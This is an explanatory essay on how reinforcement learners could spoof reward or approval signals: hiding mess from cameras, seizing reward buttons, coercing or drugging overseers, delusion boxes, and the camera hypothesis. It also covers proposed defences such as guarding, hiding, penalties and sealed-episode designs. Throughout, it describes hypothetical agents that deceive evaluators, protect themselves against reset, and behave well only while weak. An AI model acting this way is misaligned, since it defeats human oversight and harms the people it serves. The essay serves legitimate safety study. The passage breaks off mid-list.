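# How an AI system can spoof its own reward or approval signal, and the designs proposed to prevent it

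## What reward and approval signals are, and what it means to spoof one

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. The system acts, its environment returns a number called a reward that represents how well things went, and a learning procedure adjusts the system so that high rewards become more frequent. Programs have learned chess and Go this way, and developers use versions of the method to shape chat assistants' answers. Designers use the reward as a stand-in for good work because it usually rises when the work is good. Spoofing means producing a high reward, or a rating or approval that serves the same purpose, without doing the good work.

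Suppose a household robot has the job of tidying a living room. On the wall is a button, wired to the robot's charging dock, and in the evening the owner presses it if the room looks good. The robot's control program is the *agent*. Everything the program deals with, including the robot's own wheels and cameras, is its *environment*. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing what to do: given what the cameras show, pick up the cup, start vacuuming, or go back to the dock. A press reaches the agent as a *reward*, a single number, here 1 for a press and 0 for none. The agent learns to maximise a total, in which distant rewards usually count for less than near ones:

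r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ is the second, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. The sum has no term for the room.

The owner in this example is the *evaluator*, who judges the work and issues the signal. Often the evaluator is a program, usually called a *grader*, such as a test suite that runs a piece of code or a second model that scores an essay. The *reward function* is the rule that turns information about the world into a reward. An evaluator can also give *approval feedback*, which judges an action instead of a result. For example, the owner might see the robot rolling towards the rug with a bottle of bleach and give a thumbs-down because of the damage that would follow, while the rug is still fine.

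The standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes that an agent cannot spoof its reward. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of a widely used textbook, places the computation of reward outside the agent because it defines the task, and so "must be beyond its ability to change arbitrarily". The agent may still know a great deal about how its rewards are computed, just as a person can know exactly how a Rubik's cube works and still fail to solve it. This convention is sensible for stating a learning problem, but in the house, the robot's arm or software can reach the button, the owner and the memory chip in the dock.

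### The path from the room to the robot

Seven links connect a tidy room to a change in the robot.

| Link | Ordinary course | Unintended influence |
|---|---|---|
| State of the room | The robot tidies it | None; this is the route the designers want |
| Owner's perception | The owner looks round | Deceiving the senses: toys go under the sofa, a chair goes over the stain |
| Owner's judgement | The owner decides that the work was good | Swaying the judgement: flattery, pleading, threats |
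| Press | The owner pushes the button | Pressing the button with the robot's own arm |
| Wire | A pulse travels to the dock | Feeding a pulse into the wire |
| Stored number | Memory in the dock holds a 1 | Rewriting the number |
| Update | The learning procedure makes the day's behaviour more likely | Altering the procedure, so that it skips the zeros |

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, consider almost the same setup, a person with a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button, and give an example for each weak point. The example for the senses really happened. An agent that was supposed to grasp an object placed its hand so that it appeared, to the human watching, to be holding it. The other examples are hypothetical. In one, a robot with a reward button on its head bangs its head against a wall. In another, the owner's remote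 control works only with the owner's fingerprint and sends rewards over an encrypted channel. The robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and breaks one whenever the reward falls short of the maximum. Securing one step protects at most that step and the ones after it, so the fingerprint reader and the encryption don't stop the robot from coercing the owner into pressing the button.

Everitt and Hutter also prove that, for an agent that maximises its total reward, any history with the maximum reward at every step is optimal, even if corruption produced it. This does not mean that a given robot will find such a history.

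When an owner gives the reward based on what they see, the robot gains nothing by fooling its own camera. If a reward function that reads the robot's camera replaces the owner, fooling the camera becomes the easy way to get the reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes an office-cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of messes. The robot might switch off its vision so that it finds no messes, or cover them with something it can't see through.

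One suggested fix is to reward the robot for what it believes about the room instead of what it currently sees. This removes its incentive to close its eyes, because closing them gives it no reason to believe the dirt is gone. However, Majha, Sarkar and Zagami (2019) point out in *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* that the belief must also be stored in memory, where a sufficiently sophisticated agent might edit it.

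### Intended reward, observed reward, and two kinds of cheating

The *intended reward* is what the designers would want to award, and the *observed reward* is the number that the system in fact receives. On most evenings they agree. If the toys are under the sofa and the owner presses anyway, the observed reward is 1 and the intended reward 0. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey of the problem in language models and related systems, write the difference as

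Δ = r* − r̃

where r* is what the developers actually want and r̃ the reward that training uses. The evening with the hidden toys gives 0 − 1 = −1. A gap alone does not prove a spoof, though. A child may lean on the button while the room is a mess, or the owner may be away while it is spotless, and in neither case did the robot have anything to do with the error.

*Reward hacking* is the broad term for scoring highly by a route the designers did not intend. A standard example comes from CoastRunners, a video game about a boat race. The designers wanted an agent that would win the race. Instead, the agent learned to go in a small circle, repeatedly collecting points from the same targets and crashing into other boats, because this scored more than racing. The scoring rule described racing poorly, and the agent exploited this without changing the rule.

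*Reward tampering* is a kind of reward hacking in which the agent interferes with the process that produces the reward signal. Majha and colleagues imagine a cleaning agent that receives more reward the less dirt it observes, and whose reward is stored at an address in its own memory. If the agent can inspect and modify itself while running, it can write the highest possible value to that address without cleaning the floor.

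*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2019) distinguishes reward gaming, in which the agent exploits a mistake in the process that computes the reward, from reward tampering, in which the agent modifies that process. The paper sorts tampering by its target, which can be the reward function, the feedback that trains it, or the input it reads. A robot that glues a picture in front of its camera to make a task look finished has tampered with the input.

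The test works well for the boat and the memory address, but less well for cases in between. Suppose a robot earns its reward when its camera sees no mess. Sticking a picture of a clean floor on the lens is tampering. Throwing a blanket over the mess also hides it from the camera, but this looks more like gaming, because the camera and the rule both work as before and the flaw is that the rule rewards the absence of *visible* mess. Everitt and Hutter accept that their definition depends on which part of the environment one interprets as the reward function, so a description of the world and the robot's moves is not enough to tell tampering from gaming.

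Other authors define these categories differently, often using the same terms. Amodei and colleagues count both the lens and the blanket as reward hacking, which they describe as a generalisation of wireheading, an older name for tampering. Majha and colleagues separate wireheading from specification gaming (their term for exploiting flaws in the design of the reward function) and conjecture that no other type of misalignment exists. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a subset of reward hacking, but it defines hacking as exploiting a badly specified reward and wireheading as manipulating the measurement, which seem to be related but separate categories. Wang and colleagues list reward tampering among terms that are synonymous with reward hacking or close to it, but later include it in a class of "environment-level" exploits, along with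 rewriting tests and choosing a flattering camera angle. They put manipulating a judge in a different class, whereas Everitt and Hutter would count manipulating the user who gives the feedback as tampering.

The distinction is partly just vocabulary, but the 2025 paper gives a useful practical reason for it. Fixing a badly specified reward requires a better specification, while preventing tampering requires a design in which the agent does not control its reward signal and cannot gain control of it. A perfect scoring rule would have fixed the boat's behavior, but it would not prevent tampering with the memory address.

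### Where the word "wireheading" comes from

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that a weak current to certain regions of a rat's brain works as a reward. In Olds's own account, reprinted in Thompson's *James Olds* (1999), the first such animal kept returning to the corner of the box where it had received the current, and a rat with a lever that switched the current on pressed it about once every five seconds. A rat that had gone 24 hours without food stopped where it received the current and never went on to the food.

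Science fiction later supplied the word "wirehead" for a person with a wire to the brain's pleasure centre, and AI researchers borrowed it. The comparison works because the current produces the brain's signal for "good" without the food that normally goes with it. But the experimenters gave the rat its shortcut by implanting the electrode and building the lever, while researchers also worry that AI systems may find shortcuts nobody installed on purpose.

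### Learning the interface

*Learning the interface* means acquiring a good enough model of the signal's causes to plan with. A model here is whatever lets a system predict the results of an action before taking it. The household robot might first learn that rewards come on evenings when the floor is clear. With more experience, it could learn that rewards come when the owner's hand presses the button, then that anything heavy enough will push the button, then that a certain memory cell changes with each reward. These are increasingly accurate accounts of the same events, and each one gives the robot another link of the path that it could plan to act on.

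Such knowledge is not a spoof in itself. A robot that can predict that its owner will always check behind the door can use the prediction to clean there as well as elsewhere, or to clean only there.

In a story from Everitt and Hutter's 2018 report, a program maintains a computer system by watching memory and storage, blocking attacks and installing patches. Its reward depends on the system's performance and integrity. While examining a suspicious process, it finds a variable whose value correlates almost perfectly with its own reward. It learns from further monitoring that changing the variable would raise the reward far beyond the normal range. The program then starts to encrypt the whole system with a secret key so that nothing can lower the variable again. Only a program that can predict an administrator undoing the change would have a reason to take this last step.

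A system can learn to spoof its reward without representing how that reward is produced. Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 whenever a button on its head is pressed. If it accidentally bumps into a wall and presses the button, the update makes bumping into walls a little more likely, because it strengthens whatever behavior came before the reward, regardless of why the reward came. After enough bumps, the robot has a habit of bumping into walls, and it does not need to represent the button at any stage.

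A system that learns only by trial and error has to spoof the signal once by chance before training can reinforce the behaviour, so it is unlikely to learn spoofs that take many steps. If the robot must fetch a screwdriver, open the dock and bridge two contacts, it gets no reward until the final step, and random behaviour will hardly ever produce all three steps in order. A system that plans can work out the steps in its model and carry them out the first time, without ever having received a reward for anything similar. In the training logs, a spoof found by chance tends to start small and grow, while a planned one may be complete when it first appears.

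Majha and colleagues simulated how planning ability affects whether agents spoof their reward. The agents moved around square grids, 7 to 20 cells on a side, looking for a tile that dispensed reward. Stepping on a different, blue tile replaced every later reward with the largest number the program could safely handle, about 10¹⁶. Agents with limited computing power did not always go to the blue tile, but those that could plan far enough ahead did so consistently. The agents knew the grid's layout from the start, except for the dispenser's location, so the experiment is evidence about what an agent does with a model of the interface but gives little evidence about how hard it is to acquire one.

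Behaviour alone often doesn't show whether a system is planning to reach its reward or acting from habit. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, had rats run a maze to reach a pedal that stimulated their brains, and timed the first run of each day, before the animal had received any current. The average fell from over 100 seconds on the first day to about 50, then 30, then 12. Olds read this as an animal running directly to its goal, but a habit would produce the same times. Artificial agents pose the same difficulty because, as Everitt and Hutter note, a system with no explicit model of its environment may form one implicitly while learning which actions are rewarded. Moving the pedal would be more informative than timing the run, because an animal that had seen the move would go to the new spot if it were planning and the old one if it were acting from habit.

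## The human with a reward button, and the machine trained on smiles

The argument that a capable planner would spoof its own signal developed during a long dispute between Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on the safety of future AI at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. They argued mostly by email and had no superhuman system to experiment on. By December 2002 they were disagreeing on the SL4 mailing list, where Yudkowsky (2002) objected even to Hibbard's use of the word "machine" for something millions of times smarter than a human.

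The dispute was about a magazine column, *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001). Hibbard expected machines much more intelligent than people within about a hundred years and wanted a way to make them safe. Hibbard distrusted rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, because rules are ambiguous and a very intelligent machine could look for loopholes, and proposed giving the machines emotions instead. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. They would then wire this recogniser into more powerful machines as their source of reward, positive when people are happy and negative when they are not. The powerful machines would also learn to predict future happiness, and these predictions would count as reward too.

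Hibbard foresaw some ways this could go wrong. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he recommended a mother's love for each of her children as the model. He also warned against giving the machines any values in their own interest.

For the household robot, the proposal replaces the button with a program that monitors the owner's face and voice and rewards the robot whenever the owner seems happy.

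### Dolls and smiley faces

In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected that a euphoria-inducing drug would satisfy Hibbard's rule, as would enormous numbers of tiny mannequins with happy expressions. The system would appear to work as long as it could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that people would defeat it if it tried. Hibbard's reply from the next day preserves the objection.

Hibbard answered that intelligence means predicting the long-term effects of behaviour. He argued that an intelligent mind would learn that human happiness goes with family, food, freedom and meaningful work, just as a baby starts with simple values about warmth and milk and ends up loving its mother. He valued the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but had never considered replacing her with "a doll and a tape recording". This assumes that the machine's values would extend from the sound to the person,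 as Hibbard's had. It is not evident why a machine that maximises the output of a voice recogniser would come to value the speaker.

In January 2005 Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to AIXI, a system with no recogniser. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised AIXI as a mathematical definition of an ideal reinforcement learner. It considers every computable model of its environment, weights them by its experience so far, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it, but what it maximises is precisely defined. Dixon-Luinenburg and AlexMennen (2013), in a wiki entry that traces the argument to the SL4 archive, summarise Yudkowsky's conclusion that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users were trying to train it to do.

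Yudkowsky then used Hibbard's column as an example in a chapter on AI for a 2008 book about global catastrophes. He asked whether an AI that ran on such a recogniser and had enough power would tile the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley faces. Hibbard had seen a draft in June 2006. His *Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) called the scenario self-contradictory, because it required an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human face.

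Yudkowsky replied, in an email of 12 June 2006, that telling two things apart is different from classifying them. A smiley face and a human face are different strings of ones and zeros, so any program that compares them can tell them apart. But nothing in an image marks whether it counts as a smile, so the machine has to infer that from its training examples. Suppose the positive examples are photographs of smiling people, and the negative ones show cats, boats and frowning people. A rule that accepts only smiles on living human faces fits all of these examples, but so does a rule that also accepts molecular drawings of a smile, because nobody could make such drawings when the engineers collected the photographs.

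*Magical Categories*, a later essay by Yudkowsky, counts the rules a program could use to recognise smiles. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. The count alone does not show that a program would learn the wrong rule, because a learning program does not choose among these rules at random. The essay accepts that the outcome depends on which rules the program tends to learn. A recogniser might well draw the line where Hibbard wanted it, but he could not rely on intelligence alone to put it there.

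The essay's second argument holds even if the recogniser accepts exactly those human expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

By then Hibbard had changed the design. His email of 5 June 2006 describes a 2004 version with two layers of learning. The first layer learns to recognise people and their happiness, and its reinforcement is agreement from the people it currently recognises. The second learns how to behave, and its reinforcement is happiness as the first layer recognises it. Yudkowsky answered that this only changes what the machine would fake, since it could build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!"

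Hibbard also asked critics to consider a fairer version of his design, and in an email of 7 June he listed six conditions they should grant. For instance, the machine recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human does, and it counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so killing unhappy people gains it nothing. Yudkowsky thought the list was irrelevant and did not work through it.

Hibbard eventually found the flaw himself. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), he concedes that the AI would maximise its reinforcement by modifying humans to be easier to satisfy. Such an AI could meet all six conditions, since the people in its care would be alive, correctly recognised and lastingly content. Hibbard still considered the smiley-face objection mistaken, but called it moot. By then he had moved to a design whose goals refer to the agent's model of the world.

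### An apricot on a plate

*Environmental goals*, a page on Arbital, an online collection of explanations that includes many on AI safety, makes the same point with an example. Someone wants an AI to put one apricot on a plate. The AI receives video of the room, and a reward whenever a human observer sees an apricot on the plate and presses a button. As long as the observer presses the button only when a real apricot is there, learning to get the reward is the same as learning to supply the apricot. But a sufficiently capable AI could also get the reward by fooling the observer with a fake apricot or, like the household robot, by interfering with later links between the apricot and the reward: the button, the way a press registers in its input, or the input channel itself.

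The page also sketches a formal version. Let E₁ be 1 when there is an apricot on the plate and 0 otherwise, and let R be the reward. Other variables describe the rest of the world, and some of them stand for things like a robot arm resting on the button. During training, the designers restrict the AI's actions so tightly that these variables stay at 0, and as long as they do, R = E₁. Once the designers lift the restriction, some of these variables can take other values, and certain values produce a reward when the plate is empty, with less effort than providing an apricot takes.

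An AI that aims at E₁ and an AI that aims at R behave identically throughout training, so training scores can't distinguish them. The designers find out which one they have only after lifting the restriction. Arbital presents this as an untested problem and predicts that an AI trained by current methods would learn to supply apricots first and then switch to the easier routes.

The argument about seizing a reward button applies just as well to the sensors of Hibbard's machine, which has no button. A recording of a contented voice produces the same reading in a microphone as a contented owner. A photograph of a smile held up to the camera may satisfy a face recogniser, and if the system accepts praise only from its registered operator, a look-alike might be enough. Arbital's example is a television screen placed in front of the camera. Better sensors make convincing fakes harder to produce.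 If the sensors become good enough, the easiest way to get the right reading may be to drug, threaten or alter the real operator, which is close to the error that Hibbard admitted in 2012.

### The argument in five premises

Written out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The system chooses whatever it expects to bring the most signal.
2. The signal has physical causes.
3. The system models those causes well enough to predict how its actions would affect them.
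4. Some cause other than doing the task is within its reach.
5. Acting on that cause brings more signal than doing the task.

If all five are true, the system spoofs its signal. It needs no malice and no misunderstanding of what the designers wanted.

Hibbard's remark about his wife's voice is an objection to premise 1, because a person who loves someone does not choose whatever produces the most pleasant sounds. For AIXI, premise 1 is true by definition. Whether training gives real systems such a goal is an empirical question, and the answer might differ between systems.

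Premise 2 is hard to deny, since a button press, a pulse in a wire and a number in memory are all physical events. People are part of the physical world too. *The Veto Variable* (2026), summarising formal work on reward tampering, describes an agent that treats the humans who specify and enforce its goal as another part of the environment to shape.

The objection that no clever machine would mistake a smiley face for a smile concerns premise 4. If the recogniser rejects drawings, the machine can no longer use them to trigger the signal, but it could still trigger it by surgically altering real faces.

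In a 2005 book on AIXI, Hutter raised a doubt about premise 5. He expected a sufficiently intelligent agent to manipulate or threaten its human teachers if that increased its reward. But he thought AIXI would probably leave its own reward feedback alone where the reward serves the agent's survival, just as most people avoid hard drugs because the long-term consequences are bad. This protects the signal only if tampering shortens the agent's future, so it would not deter an agent that could seize its signal and stay safe afterwards.

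### Why good behaviour in tests can end

Premises 4 and 5 can go from false to true while the design stays exactly the same. Suppose a robot has 1,000 steps ahead of it and can receive a reward between 0 and 1 at each. Honest work earns 0.8 a step on average, or 800 in total. Seizing the button earns 1 a step if it succeeds and 0 a step if it fails. If the chance of success is p, seizing has an expected total of 1,000p, so it pays better than honest work when

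1,000p > 800, that is, when p > 0.8.

A weak robot might have a one in ten chance of seizing the button. An attempt then has an expected reward of 100, so the robot tidies the room instead. At an even chance the expected reward is 500, and the robot still tidies the room. After an upgrade raises the chance to 0.95, the expected reward is 950 and the robot goes for the button. It maximised the same quantity all along. Tests before the upgrade would have found no attempts, because tidying had the higher expected reward. A design can therefore pass every test while the system is weak and fail later.

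Extra training early on does not obviously help. As Yudkowsky explained in an email of 6 June 2006, a young AI cannot make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to correct it for making them. Once it can, a vast number of artificial smiles will far outweigh the programmers' frowns. *Practically a Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a system that learns to make someone want to press its reward button. It will play good chess while it is weak, but may turn to threats or blackmail when it is stronger.

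Testers can artificially raise p by leaving a reward button unguarded in a simulated house. This would catch a robot that mistakes the simulation for reality, but a robot that recognises the simulation would expect the button to be disconnected and so have no reason to press it.

In this example, seizing the button is worthwhile only if the robot's chance of success exceeds its reward per step for honest work, so raising that reward makes seizing the button less attractive. If the reward is 0.99 a step, the robot needs better than a 99% chance of success, and if it is 1, the robot has nothing to gain. However, the robot learns nothing from a reward of 1 for every step, good or bad, and if the owner gives 1 only for flawless work, the reward drops below 1 whenever the robot makes a mistake.

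### Guarding the button, hiding it and punishing attempts

A guard is meant to make premise 4 false by putting every cause except the task out of the robot's reach. While the guard works, p stays low and the calculation favours honest work. But the robot can also model the lock, the alarm and the person on watch, since they are physical things too. Arbital argues that even if a second channel, Q, reports interference with R, an AI whose range of action keeps growing will eventually be able to interfere with Q as well. Guarding the button also doesn't protect the person who presses it.

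*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) proposes a more careful design, BoMAI, in which the human operator is shut in a room with the system. BoMAI maximizes only the reward in the current episode. The episode ends when the operator leaves, and the system cannot affect the outside world before then. Taking over something outside the room would come too late to increase that reward, so premise 5 fails for every plan of that kind. The design depends on the room staying sealed and on the system having no goals beyond the episode. The operator is also still exposed to whatever the system can communicate. Like AIXI, BoMAI needs far more computation than any computer can provide.

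In 2013, Roman Yampolskiy surveyed ways to protect a reward function and concluded that the problem remained unsolved for self-improving systems above a certain capacity.

Hiding the button targets premise 3, because a robot that does not know what produces its reward cannot plan to produce it. This could work well against a weak system, but the rewards give clues to their source, which is how the household robot could trace its reward past the clear floor to the button and the memory cell. The designers cannot easily keep the robot ignorant, because tidying well requires a good model of the house and of the person who lives there.

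Punishment is aimed at premise 5, since it makes a failed attempt expensive. Let the robot lose P points if it tries to seize the button and fails. The expected total from trying is now 1,000p − (1 − p)P, and this exceeds 800 when

p > (800 + P) / (1,000 + P).

| Penalty for a failed attempt | Chance of success above which seizing pays |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.9 |
| 9,000 | 0.98 |
| 19,000 | 0.99 |
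| 199,000 | 0.999 |

The threshold is 1 − 200/(1,000 + P), so it rises toward 1 as the penalty P grows but never reaches it. No finite penalty deters a robot that is certain of success, because the penalty applies only to failures. A given penalty also has less effect when the job is longer. With 100,000 steps ahead instead of 1,000, a penalty of 1,000 raises the threshold from 0.8 to only about 0.802, because the penalty is small compared with what the robot stands to gain.

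The formula also assumes that the penalty affects the system's choices. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues more generally that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behaviour if it does not enter the agent's decision problem, however people describe it. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) similarly defines punishment in a way that requires the agent to have something at stake that it cares about, or at least acts as if it cares about.

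Sanctions can fail to deter an agent that is indifferent to them. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of language-model agents in which the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. A single agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile instructed it to create conflict, and its reasoning treated a report against it as more conflict. Anchor does not try to maximise a reward signal, so its indifference does not carry over to the robot in the calculation, for which losing points is bad by definition. But developers who want to deter a real system first have to find out whether it is more like the robot or more like Anchor.

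The punishment reaches the robot through the same channel that the robot is trying to seize, so a robot that succeeds can block the punishment along with everything else sent through it. If the owner punishes only the attempts that someone notices, a robot that learns by trial and error may learn to hide them.

Arbital suggests using penalties to teach the AI rather than to deter it. The designers repeatedly expand what the AI can do, each time opening a new and easier way to get the reward without supplying an apricot. In the early rounds, they use an extra signal to tell the AI when it has obtained its reward by a fake route. In the later rounds, they turn the signal off and see whether the AI has learned to avoid fake routes in general while still using its new abilities to supply apricots. In a comment on the page, Yudkowsky thought this well worth trying but suspected that the AI might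 learn only to avoid its own interference, and so might not keep supplying apricots if somebody else began tampering with the button.

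## The delusion box and the magic box: two thought experiments with ideal learners

The earlier calculation used a known value for the household robot's chance of seizing the button. A learner has to estimate such chances from experience, and also learn what its reward depends on. Two thought experiments, from 2011 and 2022, describe what a learner would do if it drew the best possible conclusions from its experience.

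### A box that rewrites what the agent sees

The agent in the 2011 experiment closely resembles AIXI, Hutter's ideal reinforcement learner. It starts out favouring simple models of its environment. A model that takes n bits to write as a program has a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward than AIXI across all computable environments under these weights, although AIXI does not get the highest reward in every environment. An unlucky choice of weights can stop AIXI from ever settling into optimal behaviour, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out.

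Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), give an agent of this kind a *delusion box*, which lets it rewrite its own observations. At each step the agent outputs an action and a small program. The world responds to the action with an observation, and the box runs the program on that observation before the agent receives it. At first the program leaves everything unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that turns every reward into a 1. For the household robot, the box could stand for a photograph over the lens, a pulse in the wire or an edit to the memory cell.

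Ring and Orseau consider four agents that learn in the same way but differ in their *utility*, the quantity each agent maximises.

| Agent | What it maximises | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Total reward over a fixed number of future steps | Sets its reward to 1 at every step |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as early as possible | Shows itself the shortest series of observations that counts as reaching the goal |
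| Prediction-seeking | The number of observations it predicts correctly | Feeds itself a sequence that is easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | How many hypotheses about the world it can rule out | Does not use it consistently, because it learns nothing from output it wrote itself |

The argument about the reward-seeking agent compares its average reward with and without the box. Let P be the probability the agent gives to having a delusion box, and r̄ the average reward it expects if it has one but leaves it alone. If it uses the box, it can expect at least P. If it doesn't, it can expect r̄ when there is a box and at most 1 when there is none. Using the box is therefore better when

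P > P·r̄ + (1 − P), that is, when P > 1/(2 − r̄).

If honest work earns 0.8 a step, the agent uses the box once it is about 83% sure that the box exists. It may start sooner, because the calculation assumes that honest work would earn perfect rewards if there were no box. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to become this confident.

The goal-seeking agent needs much less confidence. Its utility halves with every step of delay, so if the honest route takes ten steps and the fake one takes three, it uses the box when P exceeds 2⁻⁷, less than 1%.

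Ring and Orseau conclude that the knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for a general AI. However, it would be poor at housekeeping, because a tidy room has no value to it once it has learned what it can there. They present their results as "statements" with "arguments", and give full proofs only where they can.

### An agent that only has to survive

Up to this point, nothing can harm the agent. Ring and Orseau then place its code inside the world, where other things can read and overwrite it. They compare the reward-seeking agent with a *survival agent*, whose utility is 1 when its code matches the original and 0 otherwise.

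Their argument covers a case with only two possible programs, the original and a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and makes the box output 0. With its original code, the reward-seeking agent sets the box to 1 and gets the maximum reward. If the simpleton replaces that code, its reward is 0. Its reward is therefore 1 exactly when its code is intact, and the same is true of the survival agent's utility. The two agents maximise the same quantity, so they behave identically.

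A household robot in this position would lose interest in the room but would care a lot about an owner who might reset it. It could still watch the owner, because it has to falsify only its reward and not the rest of what it observes. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace what they observe of the world to use the box, so they might look for safety first. Ring and Orseau suggest that the goal-seeking agent could hide, eliminate threats or negotiate.

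Hutter had suggested that AIXI would probably leave its reward feedback alone where reward is a means to survival. Ring and Orseau's agent instead seeks survival for the sake of reward, so it tampers with the feedback and then protects itself. Their argument strictly applies only to an agent that already knows its environment, but they extend it to learning agents, which they expect to end up behaving the same way. A survival agent might also never repeat an action that once caused the world to delete its code for a step, even if the action had since become harmless.

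### Computing utility from a model of the world

Hibbard, whose smile-recognising machine the previous section described, thought these agents failed because their utility depended directly on observations. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes computing utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of the world from its actions and observations, then calculates utility from the state of the world according to that model.

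Hibbard uses his dogs as an everyday example. He can't see or hear them, but he believes they are resting in the kitchen and judges them to be reasonably happy. A film on television shows him things that aren't there, but it changes only his model of a make-believe world. He would avoid anything that stopped him from knowing how the dogs really are.

In symbols, the utility of a history h is

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z),

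where q is the agent's most probable model of the world, z is a possible history of the world's hidden states, and the sum runs over all such histories. The agent does best when it knows which hidden states are real, and for that it usually has to keep looking.

Hibbard proves this for a toy world of three on-off variables that mostly cycle through a pattern of seven configurations. At each step there is a 1% chance that one variable takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of the variables and gains utility by matching the third. It can use the delusion box to overwrite its observations, but this would not change the third variable, and the agent would lose track of the pattern. After 69 steps without real observations, the chance that the pattern has run undisturbed falls to about half. The agent therefore doesn't use the box.

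The proof depends on that 1% chance. In a perfectly predictable world, as Hibbard notes, an agent with an accurate model would lose nothing if it stopped looking, so it would lose nothing by deluding itself. He shows that the remedy works in examples but does not prove that it works for a broad class of agents.

A more serious difficulty is that the designers must write the utility function before the agent has a model. They can only describe what the agent should look for, for example "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". The description might match nothing in the model the agent later learns, or several things. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, replies that an agent with an inaccurate model will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. He gives the example that if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself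 while drying his hair.

But an accurate model does not determine which part of the model a description refers to. The robot could understand floors, lenses and photographs perfectly and still take "clean floor" to mean the picture reaching its camera, because the picture and the floor agreed every time the designers checked. Researchers are still developing the mathematics of such agents. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for example, extends AIXI from rewards to more general utility functions.

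### The magic box and the camera

*Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that an agent that learns its goal from observations can never separate the message from what the message is about. Michael Cohen uses a magic box to explain the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that measures how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. A camera points at the display, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward.

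The number on the box is always right. This rules out a bad scoring rule like the boat race's, and leaves only the problem of getting a correct score to the agent. Two hypotheses explain the agent's rewards:

- The box hypothesis: reward equals the number on the box.
- The camera hypothesis: reward equals the number the camera sees.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the number on the box and the number the camera sees are the same, so both hypotheses fit all past data equally well. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the lens. Its reward will then match the number on the paper, because the designers wired the reward to the camera. This result refutes the box hypothesis, but no experiment can refute the camera hypothesis, since everything the agent learns about its reward comes through the camera.

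The designers might hold up false numbers themselves during training, and press a button to tell the agent that these rewards don't count. The agent could then adopt a slightly longer camera hypothesis, in which reward is what the camera sees unless someone is pressing the button. Cohen thinks measures like this might eventually make the camera hypothesis too complicated for the agent to consider, and would like researchers to test this. If the agent infers its goal from people's behaviour instead of from a reward, a similar ambiguity remains, because it may conclude that its goal is to keep human-like actions appearing in its records.

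### What a test is worth

Suppose the agent has 1,000 steps left and considers the two hypotheses equally likely. Honest work earns 0.8 a step under either. Holding up a sheet with a 1 on it earns 1 a step if the camera hypothesis is true. If the box hypothesis is true, assume holding up the sheet earns nothing, because the agent neglects its work.

| Plan | Total if the box hypothesis is true | Total if the camera hypothesis is true | Expected total |
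|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| Hold up the paper throughout | 0 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Test for one step, then do whatever pays | 799.2 | 1,000 | 899.6 |

The agent loses at most 0.8 by testing and has an even chance of gaining 200, so the test raises its expected total from 800 to about 900. Testing would be worthwhile even if the agent gave the camera hypothesis a probability of only 0.4%. With five steps left instead of 1,000, that probability would have to be about 44%, because the agent would have less time to use the answer.

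### Six assumptions and the objections to them

Cohen and his co-authors base their conclusion on six assumptions, which Cohen sets out in the interview. They do not claim that every agent would run this test and then take control of its reward.

1. *The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.* One objection is that training may select good behaviour without producing any idea of reward. Someone who always breeds from the best dog in the litter can end up with excellent dogs, none of which knows about the breeding. Cohen answers that an agent facing a series of unfamiliar video games can do very well only by working out what counts as success in each, and for that it must treat some observation as evidence about its goal. This is a good answer for systems that have to learn new goals as they go, but a system with one narrow task may not need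 to.

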